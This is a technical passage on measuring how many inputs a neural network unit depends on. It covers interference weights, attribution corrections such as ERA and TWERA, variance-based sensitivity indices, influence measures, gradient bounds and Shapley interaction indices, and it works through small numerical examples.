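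Olah, Turner and Coerly (2025) study the same problem in small trained networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. Their simplest network compresses 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and is trained to reproduce each one at the output. Ideally, every output would have a weight of 1 from its own feature and 99 weights of 0, but 20 dimensions do not allow this. If all 100 directions have length 1, the squares of the 10,000 virtual weights must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500, and the intended weights contribute only 100 of that. For an average output, the squares of the unintended weights therefore add up to at least four times the square of the intended one. If the unintended weights are all about 0.2 in size, a unit that should copy a single feature has a participation ratio of about 21.5.

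A threshold would still work in this case, since 1 is easy to tell from 0.2. Olah and colleagues had earlier observed that some features learned by a language model have real and interference weights that overlap in size, so they built a harder example. In it, 128 inputs pass through 16 dimensions, and each output should depend on a sparse, randomly chosen set of inputs with weights between 0 and 1. Their settings imply an average of 1.6 real inputs per output. After training, some real weights were no larger than the interference weights, so no threshold could separate them.

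Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference, the unwanted part of the virtual weights. The first is the difference between each virtual weight and the weight that an ideal, uncompressed network would have. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss, the model's average prediction error. The definitions can give different results, since a weight may differ from its ideal value and still help. Both take a lot of computation to apply, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

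Training does little to remove a weight between features that are never active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) analyses this for sparse autoencoders, which researchers commonly train to extract features. In the most constrained version, training pushes features towards perpendicular directions if they are active together, and leaves the rest free to overlap. In experiments on features from a small language model, the constrained designs did selectively reduce overlap among features that were active together. Some of the largest weights may therefore survive because they never have any effect.

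*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out, however, that correlated features can benefit from sharing dimensions. If two features tend to occur together, each is evidence for the other, and a positive weight between them adds to the signal. Like an interference weight, this weight results from squeezing many features into few dimensions, but deleting it would make the unit's output less accurate. So one cannot identify interference weights by finding the weights that an uncompressed network would lack.

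### Weight size and usefulness in a trained model

The right answer is known for the toy networks. To find interference weights in a network trained on real text, Turner and colleagues rewrote their one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter transformer as direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and logits (the model's scores for each candidate next token). This produced about 331 million virtual weights. Each is a fixed product of the model's matrices because the model has no normalisation layers.

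Effectiveness is their name for the score, mentioned earlier, of how much each weight changes the model's predictions. The scale is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a weight w that leads to the logit of one candidate token,

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives the candidate. Suppose the weight adds 2 to a logit. If the candidate has a probability of 0.5, that occasion contributes ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the candidate has a probability of 0.001, it contributes about 0.002. A large weight can therefore be nearly ineffective because it promotes a token that everything else in the model makes implausible.

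Effectiveness has no sign, so it does not distinguish a weight that improves predictions from one that worsens them. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for harmful weights. In the example with a probability of 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 nats if the candidate is the correct next token and lowers it by 0.57 if not. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so estimating its average helpfulness takes a lot of text. The researchers measured effectiveness for all the weights on about 537 million tokens, but helpfulness only for a sample of weights, on a billion tokens.

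The paper's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions". In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations in capitals.

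Large weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour a Chinese full stop and the opening bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But for a feature that responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, the largest weights favour Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Across the examples, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so a reader cannot tell from size alone whether a feature's largest weights are helpful.

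Effectiveness separates helpful weights from harmful ones better than weight size does, but only among the most effective weights. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. When the researchers sorted by weight size instead, the gap at the top was smaller and appeared for only some types of connection.

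Filtering by helpfulness would still leave a long list. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Keeping about 2.4% of weights would preserve 90% of the summed helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. But even 2.4% is some 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. These sums also treat each weight separately, and removing many at once could do more or less damage than the sums suggest. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of features, and that a better way of scoring weights would not make the list much shorter.

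These results also call for caution when applied to a single unit, because both scores measure a weight's effect on the model's final predictions, whereas a count of inputs concerns its effect on the unit. An interference weight whose source is often active changes the unit's activation, even if that change has no effect on later layers or harms them, so the input belongs in the count. But the term "interference" also covers weights whose source is never active when the unit could respond, and those inputs should not be counted.

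### Reweighting by activation

Measuring every weight's effect on the loss is impractical in a large model, so researchers instead correct each virtual weight by multiplying it by a statistic of the activations, which takes less compute. For neurons, Knittel and Pfister multiply the squared virtual weight by the variance of the source's normalised activation. This is the variance contribution from the table above, and rescaling a source doesn't affect it.

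Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, face the problem with millions of learned features, all connected through the same stream. A feature that prompts their 18-layer model to name a game, for example, has many of its largest virtual weights to features with no clear relation to games. They use two corrections. If V is the virtual weight from a source with activation aₛ to a target with activation aₜ, then

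expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × average of aₛ, counting only tokens where aₜ > 0

with all other tokens entering the average as 0, and

target-weighted ERA (TWERA) = V × average of (aₛaₜ) / average of aₜ

ERA is the average contribution that the source makes while the target is active. TWERA counts tokens more heavily when the target is strongly active on them, because weak activations often have no clear meaning. Both are zero for features that are never active together, however large the weight between them. Many more of the game feature's connections made sense when sorted by TWERA.

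A small unit shows what these corrections miss. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits, let x₃ always be 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 3)

The last two terms cancel, so y is 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and 0 otherwise. Flipping either x₁ or x₂ alone changes the output half the time, so these two inputs matter equally, and x₃ has no effect.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight | 1 | 4 | 9 |
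| Squared weight × variance | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| ERA | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| TWERA | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average change in output when the input is set to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

ERA and TWERA give x₂ a score of 0 because it acts by switching the unit off, and they use only moments when the unit is on. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition badly. Both also give the constant x₃ the highest score, because they average what an input adds, whether or not it varies. Learned features are inactive on most tokens, so few are constant, but an always-active feature or a bias-like input would cause this error.

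The variance score identifies the right two inputs but rates x₂ four times as high as x₁. That ratio is correct for the pre-activation but wrong for the output, because the ReLU maps all negative values to zero. Since the score does not account for the nonlinearity, even a unit that never fires can have large variance scores. Adding up the scores is also unreliable when inputs are correlated, because the variance of a sum then includes covariance terms that belong to no single input.

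Turner and colleagues handle inhibition by recomputing the target feature's activation without the weight and passing the result through the nonlinearity. In the example, this means setting an input to 0, which does find x₂. It also finds x₃, which never varies, because setting it to 0 changes the activation. Recomputing takes more compute than multiplying a weight by an average, and the researchers say it does not scale well to the largest models.

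Ameisen and colleagues are also concerned that TWERA gives high scores to some extremely small virtual weights. They take this as a sign that it depends heavily on how often features are active together and does more than remove interference. By the rescaling argument, a high score for a small weight is not in itself an error, because a strongly active source needs only a small weight to have a large effect. A more serious problem is that ERA and TWERA cover only the direct route through the residual stream. They omit any effect that a source has on the unit through attention from another position in the text.

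An average also hides whether an interaction is frequent and weak or rare and strong. Costa and Tolooshams split the interaction between two features into three factors: the overlap of their directions, the fraction of examples on which both are active, and the average product of their activations on those examples. With an overlap of 0.5, two features that are both active on 10% of examples with an average product of 0.02 have an interaction of 0.001, the same as two that are both active on 0.1% of examples with an average product of 2. Someone studying what a unit does on ordinary text can ignore both pairs, but the second could be decisive for rare, strong responses. The measure doesn't directly score a unit's inputs, because it describes how features combine in a reconstruction and treats the two features symmetrically. But the same ambiguity affects any score that averages over a corpus.

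The corrections that take little compute have not done well in tests against a known answer. Olah and colleagues compared raw weights, ERA, TWERA and the frequency of joint activation with each weight's effect on the loss in their toy network. The results looked much more promising when they counted important weights more heavily than trivial ones. But Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt the harder toy network, but left the weights that compress the inputs untrained, and found that two other methods did far better than all four. One averages the gradient of the loss as the weights go from absent to present. The other learns a ranking of the weights by training on the loss directly.

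Arora and colleagues also kept only the top-ranked weights and measured the resulting loss, which accounts for how weights act together. With the learned ranking, the partial network had a lower loss than the complete one because the omitted weights were harmful. The comparison shows that multiplying weights by joint activity leaves much of the interference in place. It doesn't establish how far off TWERA is in a real model, because it uses one small artificial network and the two best-performing methods need access to the loss.

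One can also restrict the data instead of correcting the weights. To study addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-number sums. Most of the raw virtual weights between those features were interpretable, but a count of inputs based on them applies only to sums.

### When the weights give the right count

The weights alone give the correct count when the inputs are independent, all have the same variance, and the unit operates in its linear range. Each input's contribution to the output variance is then proportional to its squared weight, so the participation ratio of the squared weights equals that of the variance shares. The ReLU unit with ten standard normal inputs and weights of 1 meets these conditions if its bias is +20, because it is then practically always on. The count of 10 is correct in that case. With the bias of −20 used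 above, the weights still give a count of 10, but the correct count is 0.

The linear range matters less for ranking the inputs than for counting them. With independent standard normal inputs, a larger weight means a larger effect on the output at any bias, as long as the unit fires at all. But the sizes of the effects, and therefore the count, still depend on the nonlinearity.

The normalisation layers in transformers do not give a neuron's inputs equal variance. They divide the whole stream by a single number, so some coordinates, and some upstream components, still vary much more than others. This matters more in some models than in others, and Knittel and Pfister found that in some models virtual weights alone rank a neuron's inputs almost as well as their full score does. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input makes the weights comparable, and the standard deviations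 can be estimated in a single pass over a sample of text.

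## Measuring each input's share of the output's variance

An input's squared weight times its variance gives its contribution to the pre-activation's variance, but the nonlinearity can change that contribution before it reaches the output. Variance-based sensitivity analysis, a standard way to find out which inputs matter in a computer simulation, measures each input's contribution to the output's variance. It only requires evaluating the function, so it works equally well for a neuron, a gated unit or a feature several layers deep. This section assumes that the inputs vary independently. Correlated inputs, which are usual in trained networks, need separate treatment.

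### Splitting the output into uncorrelated terms

The method rests on the ANOVA decomposition (short for analysis of variance). Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace it to Wassily Hoeffding's work in statistics in 1948 and Ilya Sobol's work on numerical integration in 1969. It writes any function with finite variance as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to a term that involves all the inputs:

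f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the average output. The term f₁ is the average output over all the other inputs when x₁ is held fixed, minus f₀. Similarly, f₁₂ is the average over the remaining inputs when x₁ and x₂ are held fixed, minus f₀, f₁ and f₂. In general, each term is the average output when its own inputs are held fixed, minus every term that belongs to a smaller subset of those inputs.

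Each term built this way averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. Now take two different terms. At least one of them contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the output:

Var(f) = Σ Var(fᵢ) + Σ Var(fᵢⱼ) + …

The terms are uncorrelated because the inputs are independent. If the inputs were correlated, fixing some of them would change the distribution of the rest, and the terms would generally be correlated.

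### The first-order and total index

A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ − 1 terms besides the constant, far too many to compute. Two summaries per input are usually enough. With E for an average and a vertical bar for "given", they are

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(fᵢ) / Var(f) = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

total index: Tᵢ = (variance of all terms that involve xᵢ) / Var(f) = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

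The first-order index is the fraction of the variance explained by knowing xᵢ alone. The total index is the fraction that stays unexplained when one knows every input except xᵢ. This resembles the earlier distinction between sufficient and necessary inputs. Analysts use the first-order index to rank inputs and the total index to decide which ones they can ignore, according to *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020).

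An input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, because it includes the same term and possibly more. The first-order indices add up to at most 1, while the total indices add up to at least 1 because a term with three inputs, for example, is counted three times. The sum of the total indices is called the mean dimension and measures how much the inputs interact. Its lower limit of 1 is a form of the Efron–Stein inequality, which *A note on Talagrand's variance bound in terms of influences* (2010) presents for independent inputs of any kind. At least one of a unit's n inputs therefore has a total index of 1/n or more.

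A linear unit has no interactions, so both indices equal the variance share introduced earlier:

Sᵢ = Tᵢ = wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) / (w₁² Var(x₁) + … + wₙ² Var(xₙ))

If the weights are 3, 1 and −0.5 and the inputs' standard deviations are 1, 2 and 4, the inputs contribute 9, 4 and 4 to the output's variance, or 53%, 24% and 24% of it.

A nonlinearity separates the two indices. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

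y = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

The output is 3 when both inputs are +1, 1 when only x₁ is +1, and 0 in the other two cases. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 1.5. The average output is 2 when x₁ is +1 and 0 when x₁ is −1. These two averages have a variance of 1, so S₁ = 1/1.5 = 67%. For x₂ the averages are 1.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.25, so S₂ = 17%. The remaining 17% comes from the interaction between the two inputs and counts towards both total indices.

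| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pre-activation's variance | 80% | 20% |
| First-order index of the output | 67% | 17% |
| Total index of the output | 83% | 33% |

x₁ and x₂ interact because x₂ affects the output only when x₁ is +1. Knowing x₁ alone leaves a third of the output's variance unexplained, considerably more than one would expect from the pre-activation.

The gap can be wider. In the earlier example of a ReLU applied to 8x₁ + x₂ − 8, where x₁ is a fair bit and x₂ is standard normal, x₁ alone explains 19% of the output's variance, but its total index is 59%. For x₂ the figures are 41% and 81%. x₁ determines whether x₂ has any effect, but its first-order index makes it look like a minor input.

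### Inputs of plus or minus one

When every input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the decomposition becomes an ordinary polynomial. Any function of such inputs has exactly one expression as a sum of products in which no input appears twice. For the unit above it is

y = 1 + x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂

Mathematicians call this the Fourier expansion. A product of distinct inputs averages to zero over each of them, so the terms of the expansion are the ANOVA terms. A product of ±1 values has variance 1, so each term's variance is its squared coefficient, and the total variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, as before. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) gives the same expansion for bits of 0 and 1, after replacing each bit x with 2x − 1.

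The expansion also connects the total index to influence, which for a Boolean function was the probability that flipping a bit changes the output. Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2014), in *On the sum of the L1 influences of bounded functions*, extend influence to real-valued functions by averaging a power of half the change in output. With the second power this is the L2 influence:

L2 influence of i = average of ((f(x) − f(x with xᵢ flipped)) / 2)²

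Flipping xᵢ reverses the sign of every term that contains it and leaves the others alone. Half the change is therefore exactly the sum of the terms that involve xᵢ, and its average square is their variance. Dividing by the variance of the output gives the total index:

Tᵢ = (L2 influence of i) / Var(f)

In the example, flipping x₂ changes the output by 2 when x₁ is +1 and by 0 otherwise. Half the change is therefore 1 or 0 in size, and its square averages 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by the output's variance, 1.5, gives the 33% in the table.

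### Estimating the total index by redrawing one input

Inputs that take more than two values have no single "flip", but one can redraw them. The procedure for input i is:

1. Draw a random example and compute the output.
2. Replace input i with a fresh value from its own distribution, for instance its value on another random example. Keep all the other inputs and recompute the output.
3. Square the change in output.
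4. Repeat this N times, average the squares and divide by twice the output's variance.

The factor of two arises because the average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance. With the other inputs held fixed, the old and new outputs are two such draws, so their average squared difference is twice the variance that xᵢ causes at that setting. Averaging over settings of the other inputs gives twice the numerator of Tᵢ. In the example, redrawing x₁ changes its sign half the time, and the output then changes by 3 or by 1, depending on x₂. The average squared change is ½ × (9 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and dividing by twice the output's variance gives 2.5/(2 × 1.5), or 83%.

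Hoyt and Owen credit the formula to Michiel Jansen, who published it in 1999. Puy and colleagues compared it with seven alternatives on randomly generated functions of 3 to 100 inputs, varying the input distributions, the sampling method and the number of evaluations. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate both for ranking inputs and for recovering the true values.

The number of function evaluations grows with the number of inputs, d. Drawing N new examples for every input takes 2Nd evaluations. Reusing each example as the starting point for all d inputs reduces this to N(d + 1). A third scheme, called winding stairs, takes Nd + 1. It redraws the inputs one after another without resetting them and compares each output with the one before. For the 33,792 earlier neurons that feed a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small, a thousand examples require about 34 million evaluations under either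 of the last two schemes. That is impractical if each evaluation means running the whole model. It is easy for a single neuron, because the whole sum doesn't have to be recomputed when one input is redrawn. The pre-activation shifts by the input's weight times its change, apart from a slight effect on the normalising divisor.

When examples are reused, one with an extreme output affects all d estimates, so their errors tend to be positively correlated. Hoyt and Owen show that this can make the sum of the indices less accurate than with fresh examples, even though fresh examples require about twice as many evaluations. For a function without interactions, all three schemes are equally accurate, so the extra evaluations are wasted. On a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 pixels as inputs, winding stairs did best.

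The typical error of an estimate from N examples falls in proportion to 1/√N, provided that the fourth power of the output has a finite average. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples. For x₂ in the small unit, the standard error is about 0.018 with 1,000 examples, against a true index of 0.333. Inputs that rarely affect the output are much harder to measure. If redrawing an input changes the output only once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 attempts will change it. In that case the estimate is zero, however large the effect.

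### When thousands of inputs each have a tiny index

If a linear unit has 1,000 independent normal inputs that contribute equally, each input has an index of 0.001. The redraw estimator is accurate here because every squared change is small, which keeps the error small. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is about 4.5% of the index. An input with no effect gets an estimate of exactly zero.

First-order indices are harder to estimate. One common method redraws every input except xᵢ, multiplies the old output by the new one, averages the products and subtracts the squared mean. In the same unit, the two outputs are almost unrelated, so the products vary widely and the standard error is about 0.03, thirty times the index.

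Methods that work from recorded data have a similar difficulty. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, wanted first-order indices for models of analog neural networks with 10,000 to 100,000 inputs, whose values they could not set. Their method sorts the recorded examples into bins by the value of xᵢ, computes the output's variance in each bin, and averages these variances. The estimate of Sᵢ is the fraction by which this average falls below the output's overall variance. The method uses the same N examples for every input, so the number of model evaluations does not depend on d.

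In one test, a model had ten inputs with indices between roughly 0.1 and 0.001 and 990 with indices around 0.0001. True first-order indices cannot add up to more than 1, but with 1,000 examples the estimates added up to far more, because sampling noise had given many negligible inputs sizeable positive scores. Portone and colleagues prove that for an input whose index is exactly zero, the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, whereas the error for any other input falls only as 1/√N. They use this difference to screen inputs. A true index cannot be negative, so negative estimates must come from noise, and their spread indicates how large the noise is. They discard every estimate below four times that spread.

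This removes spurious inputs, but it can also discard weak inputs that matter collectively. In the test, the 990 weak inputs together account for about a tenth of the variance. The method also covers only first-order indices, because getting usable total indices from recorded data without redraws would take far more data. In another of the paper's test functions, also with 1,000 inputs, first-order effects explain only 35% of the variance and interactions explain the rest.

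The choice of bins also affects the estimates. With normally distributed inputs, the usual bins, which each hold the same number of examples, clearly biased one index even at 100,000 examples. Bins of equal width did better. Portone and colleagues also tested inputs that are often exactly zero and otherwise spread over a range, since their analog networks have inputs like this. Many neurons in trained networks have activations of the same form, and a large cluster at zero makes it impossible to form bins with equal numbers of examples.

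When evaluations take too long to repeat for thousands of redraws, analysts often fit a faster approximation to a few evaluations and compute the indices from that. Changing one input at a time in those evaluations still helps to identify negligible inputs. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) added 12 weak inputs to a function of eight inputs and tried to screen out the negligible ones using a threshold of 0.001 on the rescaled total index. Two designs that only spread the evaluations evenly over the input space left many weak inputs above the threshold and badly underestimated the first input's index. Designs that changed one input at a time put the negligible inputs below the threshold in most repetitions.

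Any fixed threshold on individual inputs can fail, though, when many inputs each contribute a little. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, give 5% as an example of a total index below which an input might be called unimportant. By that rule, the linear unit with 1,000 equal inputs has no important inputs. It is safer to add up the total indices of all the inputs to be dropped. The best prediction from the remaining inputs loses at most this share of the variance, because every term it loses involves at least one dropped input.

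### Rare large effects and frequent small ones

Variance squares every change, so one change of 10 counts as much as a hundred changes of 1. The L1 influence averages the absolute value of half the change and counts changes in proportion to their size. For a function whose values are all +1 or −1 the two influences are equal, since half the change is always 0 or 1 in size. For other functions they can rank inputs differently. Suppose that

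y = 0.5x₁ + 10x₂x₃

where x₁ and x₂ are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₃ is a gate that is 1 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| How often flipping it changes the output | 100% | 1% |
| Half the change, when there is one | 0.5 | 10 |
| L1 influence | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| L2 influence | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total index | 20% | 80% |

x₁ has five times the L1 influence of x₂, but x₂ has four times the L2 influence of x₁. Both rankings are valid. Of the two, only x₁ has any effect on a typical example, so L1 is better for describing the unit's everyday behaviour. L2 is better if the unit's purpose is to produce rare, strong responses, or if errors are penalised in proportion to their square.

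Computing both L1 and L2 takes no extra evaluations, and comparing them helps separate how often an input affects the output from how much it changes it. If an input changes the output by the same amount whenever it has an effect, L2/L1 is half that amount and L1²/L2 is the fraction of examples affected. For x₂ these ratios are 10 and 1%.

L1 also gives a large group of weak inputs a bigger share of the total influence than L2 does. In a linear unit with ±1 inputs, an input's L1 influence is the size of its weight, and its L2 influence is the square of its weight. If one weight is 10 and a hundred others are 1, the first input has 9% of the summed L1 influence but 50% of the summed L2 influence. A count based on L1 would make this unit's dependence look much more spread out across its inputs.

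L1 influence has the disadvantage of not coming with a decomposition. Bačkurs and Bavarian (2013) note in *On the sum of L1 influences* that L1 influences have no easy expression in terms of Fourier coefficients, which made it hard even to bound their sum. Filmus and colleagues later showed that if a function's values lie between −1 and 1 and no term involves more than d inputs, its L1 influences add up to at most d². The L2 influences of such a function add up to at most d, and Filmus and colleagues conjecture that the same bound holds for L1.

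*On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (Keller, 2018) compares two ways of extending influence to 0/1-valued functions of continuous inputs. The first is the probability that the other inputs take values for which changing xᵢ can change the output. The second is the average variance that xᵢ causes, which is the numerator of the total index. Keller's example is a function that returns 1 only if all n inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, exceed 1/n. With 100 inputs, the first definition gives each input an influence of about 0.37, the probability that the other 99 all exceed 0.01. The second gives about 0.0037, because even when the other 99 all exceed 0.01, the remaining input falls below it only 1% of the time. The first definition is of little use for a real-valued unit because, like the exact count, it does not distinguish a negligible weight from a large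 one.

### Gradients as a cheap substitute

Redrawing requires at least one evaluation per input per example. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, gives the slope of the output with respect to every input in a single backward pass. This suggests a cheaper score, the average squared slope:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

It takes N gradient computations in place of N(d + 1) evaluations, so for a unit with 30,000 inputs the saving is enormous. (Averaging the absolute slope gives a counterpart of the L1 influence, which Cordero-Erausquin and Ledoux (2011), in *Hypercontractive measures, Talagrand's inequality, and influences*, discuss under the name of geometric influence.)

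The squared slope has a proven relation to the total index. A Poincaré inequality limits how much a function of one variable can vary if its slope is small. For an input with a given distribution, there may be a constant C such that any function g of that input satisfies

Var(g) ≤ C × E[(slope of g)²]

To apply this to a unit, hold every input except xᵢ fixed. The output is then a function of xᵢ alone, and its variance is at most C times its average squared slope. Averaging both sides over the other inputs and dividing by the output's variance gives the bound that Roustant and colleagues use:

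Tᵢ ≤ C × νᵢ / Var(f)

If xᵢ is normally distributed, C equals its variance. For any other distribution, C is at least the variance. For example, a uniform input on an interval of length 1 has a variance of 1/12 (about 0.083) and a C of 1/π² (about 0.101).

For a linear unit with normal inputs, the bound is exact, because the slope is wᵢ everywhere and the right-hand side becomes the variance share. For a neuron with a nonlinearity, the slope with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ times the slope of the nonlinearity, which is the same for every input. The bound therefore ranks normal inputs by squared weight times variance, the same order as their shares of the pre-activation's variance. Gradients add information about the ranking only for gated units and units several layers away from the inputs.

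For a ReLU unit with normal inputs and a pre-activation centred on zero, the bound is about 1.47 times the input's share of the pre-activation variance. The bound is very close to the true total index when that share is small. If one input accounts for all of the pre-activation variance, the bound is about 1.47, although no total index can exceed 1.

A low bound is good evidence that an input is negligible, but a high one may mean very little. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) warns that such bounds can be well above the index they limit, especially for interactions. A function with small, steep ripples makes this clear. Let

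y = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

with standard normal inputs. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, and the total index of x₂ is 0.00005. But its slope with respect to x₂ varies between −1 and 1, so the bound is 0.5, ten thousand times too high.

The bound also depends on how one expresses the inputs. Take the sum of two standard normal inputs, each with a total index of 1/2. Roustant and colleagues replace each input with its percentile, a number that is uniform between 0 and 1. The output and the total indices stay the same, but the average squared slope becomes infinite, because near 0 and 1 a tiny change in percentile corresponds to a large change in the input. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a version of the bound that can remedy this by giving less weight to slopes in such regions. In the percentile example, a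 weight that exactly cancels the increase in the squared slopes brings the bound back to the correct value of 1/2.

Cases where the score is far too low are more dangerous. A unit that returns 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so its average squared slope is zero even if one input determines the output completely. The Poincaré inequality does not apply here because it requires a function without jumps.

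The same failure occurs with smooth functions if the input's distribution has a gap. Roustant and colleagues describe an input that is uniform over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and a function that is 0 on the first interval, 1 on the second, and rises smoothly between them. The slope is zero everywhere the input can fall, so νᵢ is 0 while the total index is 1. No finite C exists for such a distribution.

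A network unit can come close to this. Suppose a unit applies the logistic function to 20x₁ − 10, where x₁ is a fair bit. The output is almost exactly 0 or 1, depending only on x₁, but the curve is almost flat at both values. Using the variance of x₁ as the constant, as for a normal input, would give a supposed upper bound on its total index of less than one millionth. The redraw estimator gives the correct value of 1 because it compares the outputs at the two values x₁ actually takes. Learned features that are either off or strongly on have the same kind of gap between their values, so a low gradient score is not a safe reason to drop them.

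## Inputs that matter only together

A first-order index can be 0 for an input that the output depends on completely. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

y = x₁x₂

y equals x₂ when x₁ is +1 and −x₂ when x₁ is −1, and it averages 0 in both cases. Knowing x₁ alone therefore explains none of the variance. The same is true of x₂, so both first-order indices are 0. But flipping the sign of either input always flips the sign of the output, so both total indices are 1. All of the variance comes from the ANOVA term that involves both inputs.

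Gated neurons compute products of this kind. In the earlier example, y = Swish(x₁) × x₂, suppose the inputs are now independent standard normals. The first-order index of x₁ is 0, because x₂ averages 0 and the average output is therefore 0 whatever the value of x₁. The first-order index of x₂ is 12%, because Swish(x₁) has a positive average of about 0.21. The interaction accounts for the other 88% of the variance, so the total index is 88% for x₁ and 100% for x₂.

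In a full gated neuron, every input enters both weighted sums. When z = w·x is small, Swish(z) is close to z/2, so the unit computes roughly half of (w·x)(v·x). Expanding this gives xᵢxⱼ a coefficient of (wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ)/2, so almost any two inputs interact at least slightly.

The size of an interaction also depends on the inputs' averages. In y = (x₁ + 3)x₂, with ±1 inputs, the output is 3x₂ plus the product x₁x₂. The two terms contribute 9 and 1 to the variance, so the interaction's share is 10%.

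### Scoring a pair

The simplest score for a pair is its own term's share of the variance:

Sᵢⱼ = Var(fᵢⱼ) / Var(f) = Var(E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ]) / Var(f) − Sᵢ − Sⱼ

S₁₂ is the share of the output's variance that knowing both inputs explains beyond what each explains alone. For the product it is 1. An OR of two fair bits has a variance of 3/16. Its average output is 1 when x₁ is 1 and 1/2 when x₁ is 0, and these averages have a variance of 1/16. So S₁ is 1/3, and by symmetry so is S₂, which leaves 1/3 for S₁₂.

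An AND of two fair bits has the same three indices as an OR, because exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns one into the other. The indices differ when the inputs are rarely on, as most learned features are. If each bit is 1 only 10% of the time, the interaction accounts for 5% of the variance of the OR and 82% of the variance of the AND.

Since a variance cannot be negative, Sᵢⱼ does not show whether two inputs reinforce or replace each other. The Shapley interaction index does. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where v(T) is the value that a group of players T can obtain. Here the players are inputs, and v(T) can be the unit's output on one example when the inputs in T keep their values and a baseline replaces the rest. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, build the index from the quantity

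Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

which is how much more input i adds to the output when j is present than when it is absent. The index is a weighted average of this over all sets T of the other n − 2 inputs:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

where |T| is the number of inputs in T. The weights add up to 1, and each size of T gets the same total weight.

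With only two inputs, T is always empty. For the product at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with a baseline of 0, the index is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. At (1, 1), it is also 1 for the AND, but 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR. The index is positive when each input adds more if the other is present, and negative when it adds less, as in the OR, where either input is enough. In an OR of three bits that are all on, the index for any pair is −0.5, the average of Δ = −1 with the third bit off and Δ = 0 with it on.

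The sign of the index applies to a single example. For the product, the index is +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ, so it averages 0 over the data even though the interaction accounts for all the variance. Averaging the absolute or squared index avoids this cancellation.

The index is also not a share of the output, because the ordinary Shapley values of the single inputs already add up to the whole difference between the actual and baseline outputs, as Tsai and colleagues point out. In the product at (1, 1), each input has a Shapley value of 1/2, so adding the pair's index of 1 gives 2, twice the output. Their alternative, Faith-Shap, fits v with a polynomial that includes interactions up to a chosen order. At order two, it gives each input 0 and the pair 1.

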